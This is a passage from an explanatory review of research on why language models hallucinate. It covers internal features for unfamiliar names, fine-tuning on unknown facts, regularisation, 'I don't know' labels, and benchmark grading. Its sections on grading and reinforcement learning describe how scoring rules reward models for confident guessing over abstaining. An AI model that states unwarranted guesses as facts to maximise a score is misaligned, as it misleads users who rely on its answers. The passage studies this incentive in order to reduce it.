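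These features explain only part of the behaviour. Activating the unknown-name features alone did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the changes had to be much larger than normal activity to have a clear effect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) also attributes hallucination to a circuit that controls whether a model answers or abstains, and includes experiments on ten open models from five families.

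A signal about the particular question would be more useful than one about the name. In a smaller Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature that is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is under investigation. When the model answered a question, this feature was typically stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's activations therefore contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong, but it often answered anyway.

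### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also weaken the link between knowing a fact and stating it. If an example answer contains a fact the base model lacks, the model learns to state something it could not have recalled. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked each question 170 times, varying the example prompts and the amount of randomness, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

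The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it became less accurate on other questions. A simple equation described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set, and accuracy is in percent. If half the set is known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned the known half, and it drops to 36.4% after the model has learned the unknown half too.

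The model also lost facts that it had known securely. After long training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly at the start was 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning set. The model did better after training on facts that it sometimes got right than after training on facts that it already knew very well.

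Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled which facts the model had learned by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained the model on facts about some of these people. When they fine-tuned it on one kind of fact, such as university, using only people it had not learned about, its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for the people it had learned about. Accuracy on other kinds of fact also fell, but by less.

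The total share of unknown facts mattered less than whether the model also saw known facts of the same kind. A small number of unknown universities did a lot of damage when the fine-tuning set contained no known universities, but much less when it contained some.

Dang and colleagues trace this to attention. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name just before stating the fact, and its accuracy fell too. The damage spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, not to those that were only similar in meaning. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy. These results are consistent with the model giving a typical answer for the type of question when it attends too little to the name, as someone might guess Budapest for any Hungarian. But other changes to the weights could explain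 the changes in both attention and accuracy, and the experiment did not trace the false answers to particular people.

### Early stopping and other regularisation

Stopping training early prevented most of the damage from unknown facts in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training data barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of the facts, and the unknown ones lowered its accuracy. Early stopping worked because the harmful examples were the slowest to learn. It may work less well when a model learns many tasks at once, each with its own best stopping point.

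Other forms of regularisation may not have the same effect. Weight decay removes weights that reduce the loss too little to justify their size. A weight that links one obscure chemist to Szeged reduces the loss only in the few texts that mention him, whereas the weights that link Hungarian names to Budapest reduce it in texts about thousands of people. Strong weight decay should therefore remove the rare fact first, leaving the model to guess Budapest.

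Label smoothing lowers the correct word's target from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ and spreads the remaining $\epsilon$ evenly over the whole vocabulary. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100,000 words, each word's target rises by one millionth. This makes the model less confident, but it adds the same amount to the targets for Vienna, Szeged and "banana" and gives no special support to "I don't know". Dropout switches off random units during training, so an association survives only if several units carry it. That could make a stored fact more robust, or make it harder to store a fact that appears once. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and testing them would require counting wrong answers and abstentions separately.

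### The price of "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answer to every unknown fact in the fine-tuning set with "I don't know". These facts made up half the set. They reported accuracy only for the test questions that the model answered, so the table converts their results into shares of all questions.

| Label for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
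| The real answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The real answer | Long | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Long | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels cut wrong answers by almost 35 percentage points and correct answers by about 7. The model therefore declined some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and it still answered more than a fifth of all questions wrongly. Accuracy among the answered questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but this measure doesn't count the correct answers lost. The experiment covered one model and short factual questions, so the trade-off could be better or worse for a long biography, where a model can also leave out a single doubtful detail.

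Instructions in the prompt can also make models decline answerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older models on 50 items and found that an instruction to abstain without sufficient evidence eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. However, both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The paper's second test cannot measure this problem, because the models were supposed to decline all 100 questions and a program that declined everything would get a perfect score.

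### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth allowed partial credit, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

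They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability *c* of being correct then has an expected score of

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the 2025 paper prints 2.

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability of being correct to each of its answers to 60 questions and a 30% probability to each of its answers to another 40, and that these probabilities are accurate. If it answers all 100 questions, it averages 69 right and 31 wrong. If it declines the 40 uncertain ones, it averages 57 right and 3 wrong.

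| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it declines 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 50% | 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 75% | 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | −210 | 30 |

The first row shows ordinary grading, under which the model with ten times as many errors scores higher. Even if a model's confidence is perfectly accurate, abstaining removes 12 correct answers along with 28 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the model is used, so Kalai and colleagues want each test to specify its threshold. A model could then adjust how readily it answers, and testers could check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises.

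The same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers with below-average rewards less likely. Like unlearning in an associative memory, this acts on states that the network reaches by itself, so it can weaken a false combination that no training text contains. Unlike the original unlearning procedure, it can avoid weakening correct answers, because the grader checks them. But if wrong answers and abstentions both receive a reward of zero, training does not favor abstention over a wrong answer, and any lucky guess makes guessing more likely. Penalizing errors makes abstention more likely when the model is usually wrong. For this to help with people not covered by the training questions, the model must also learn to connect abstention with a general signal, such as the features for unfamiliar names.

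*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, again describes both next-word training and grading by accuracy as rewarding unwarranted guesses. The mathematics establishes which strategy scores best, but to find out how much of the guessing in current models comes from the choice of tests, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under both grading rules. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

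### Accuracy and abstention in a 2026 model

A model can be highly accurate and still have a strong tendency to guess. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. This was the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but its hallucination rate on the same test was nearly 90%.

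The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate only over the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which were 43% of the total. If the model gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of those, it was wrong on roughly 38% of all questions and declined about 5%. About 40% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. The questions are hard enough that 57% was a record, so the model's error rate on everyday questions is probably much lower. The website calls this outcome "structurally inevitable", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it is avoidable because a model can abstain.

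An imaginary model might answer 45% of the same questions correctly, get 15% wrong and decline 40%. Its accuracy would be 12 points lower than GPT-5.5's, but its hallucination rate would be 27%. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it would score 30 points per 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 would score about 19.
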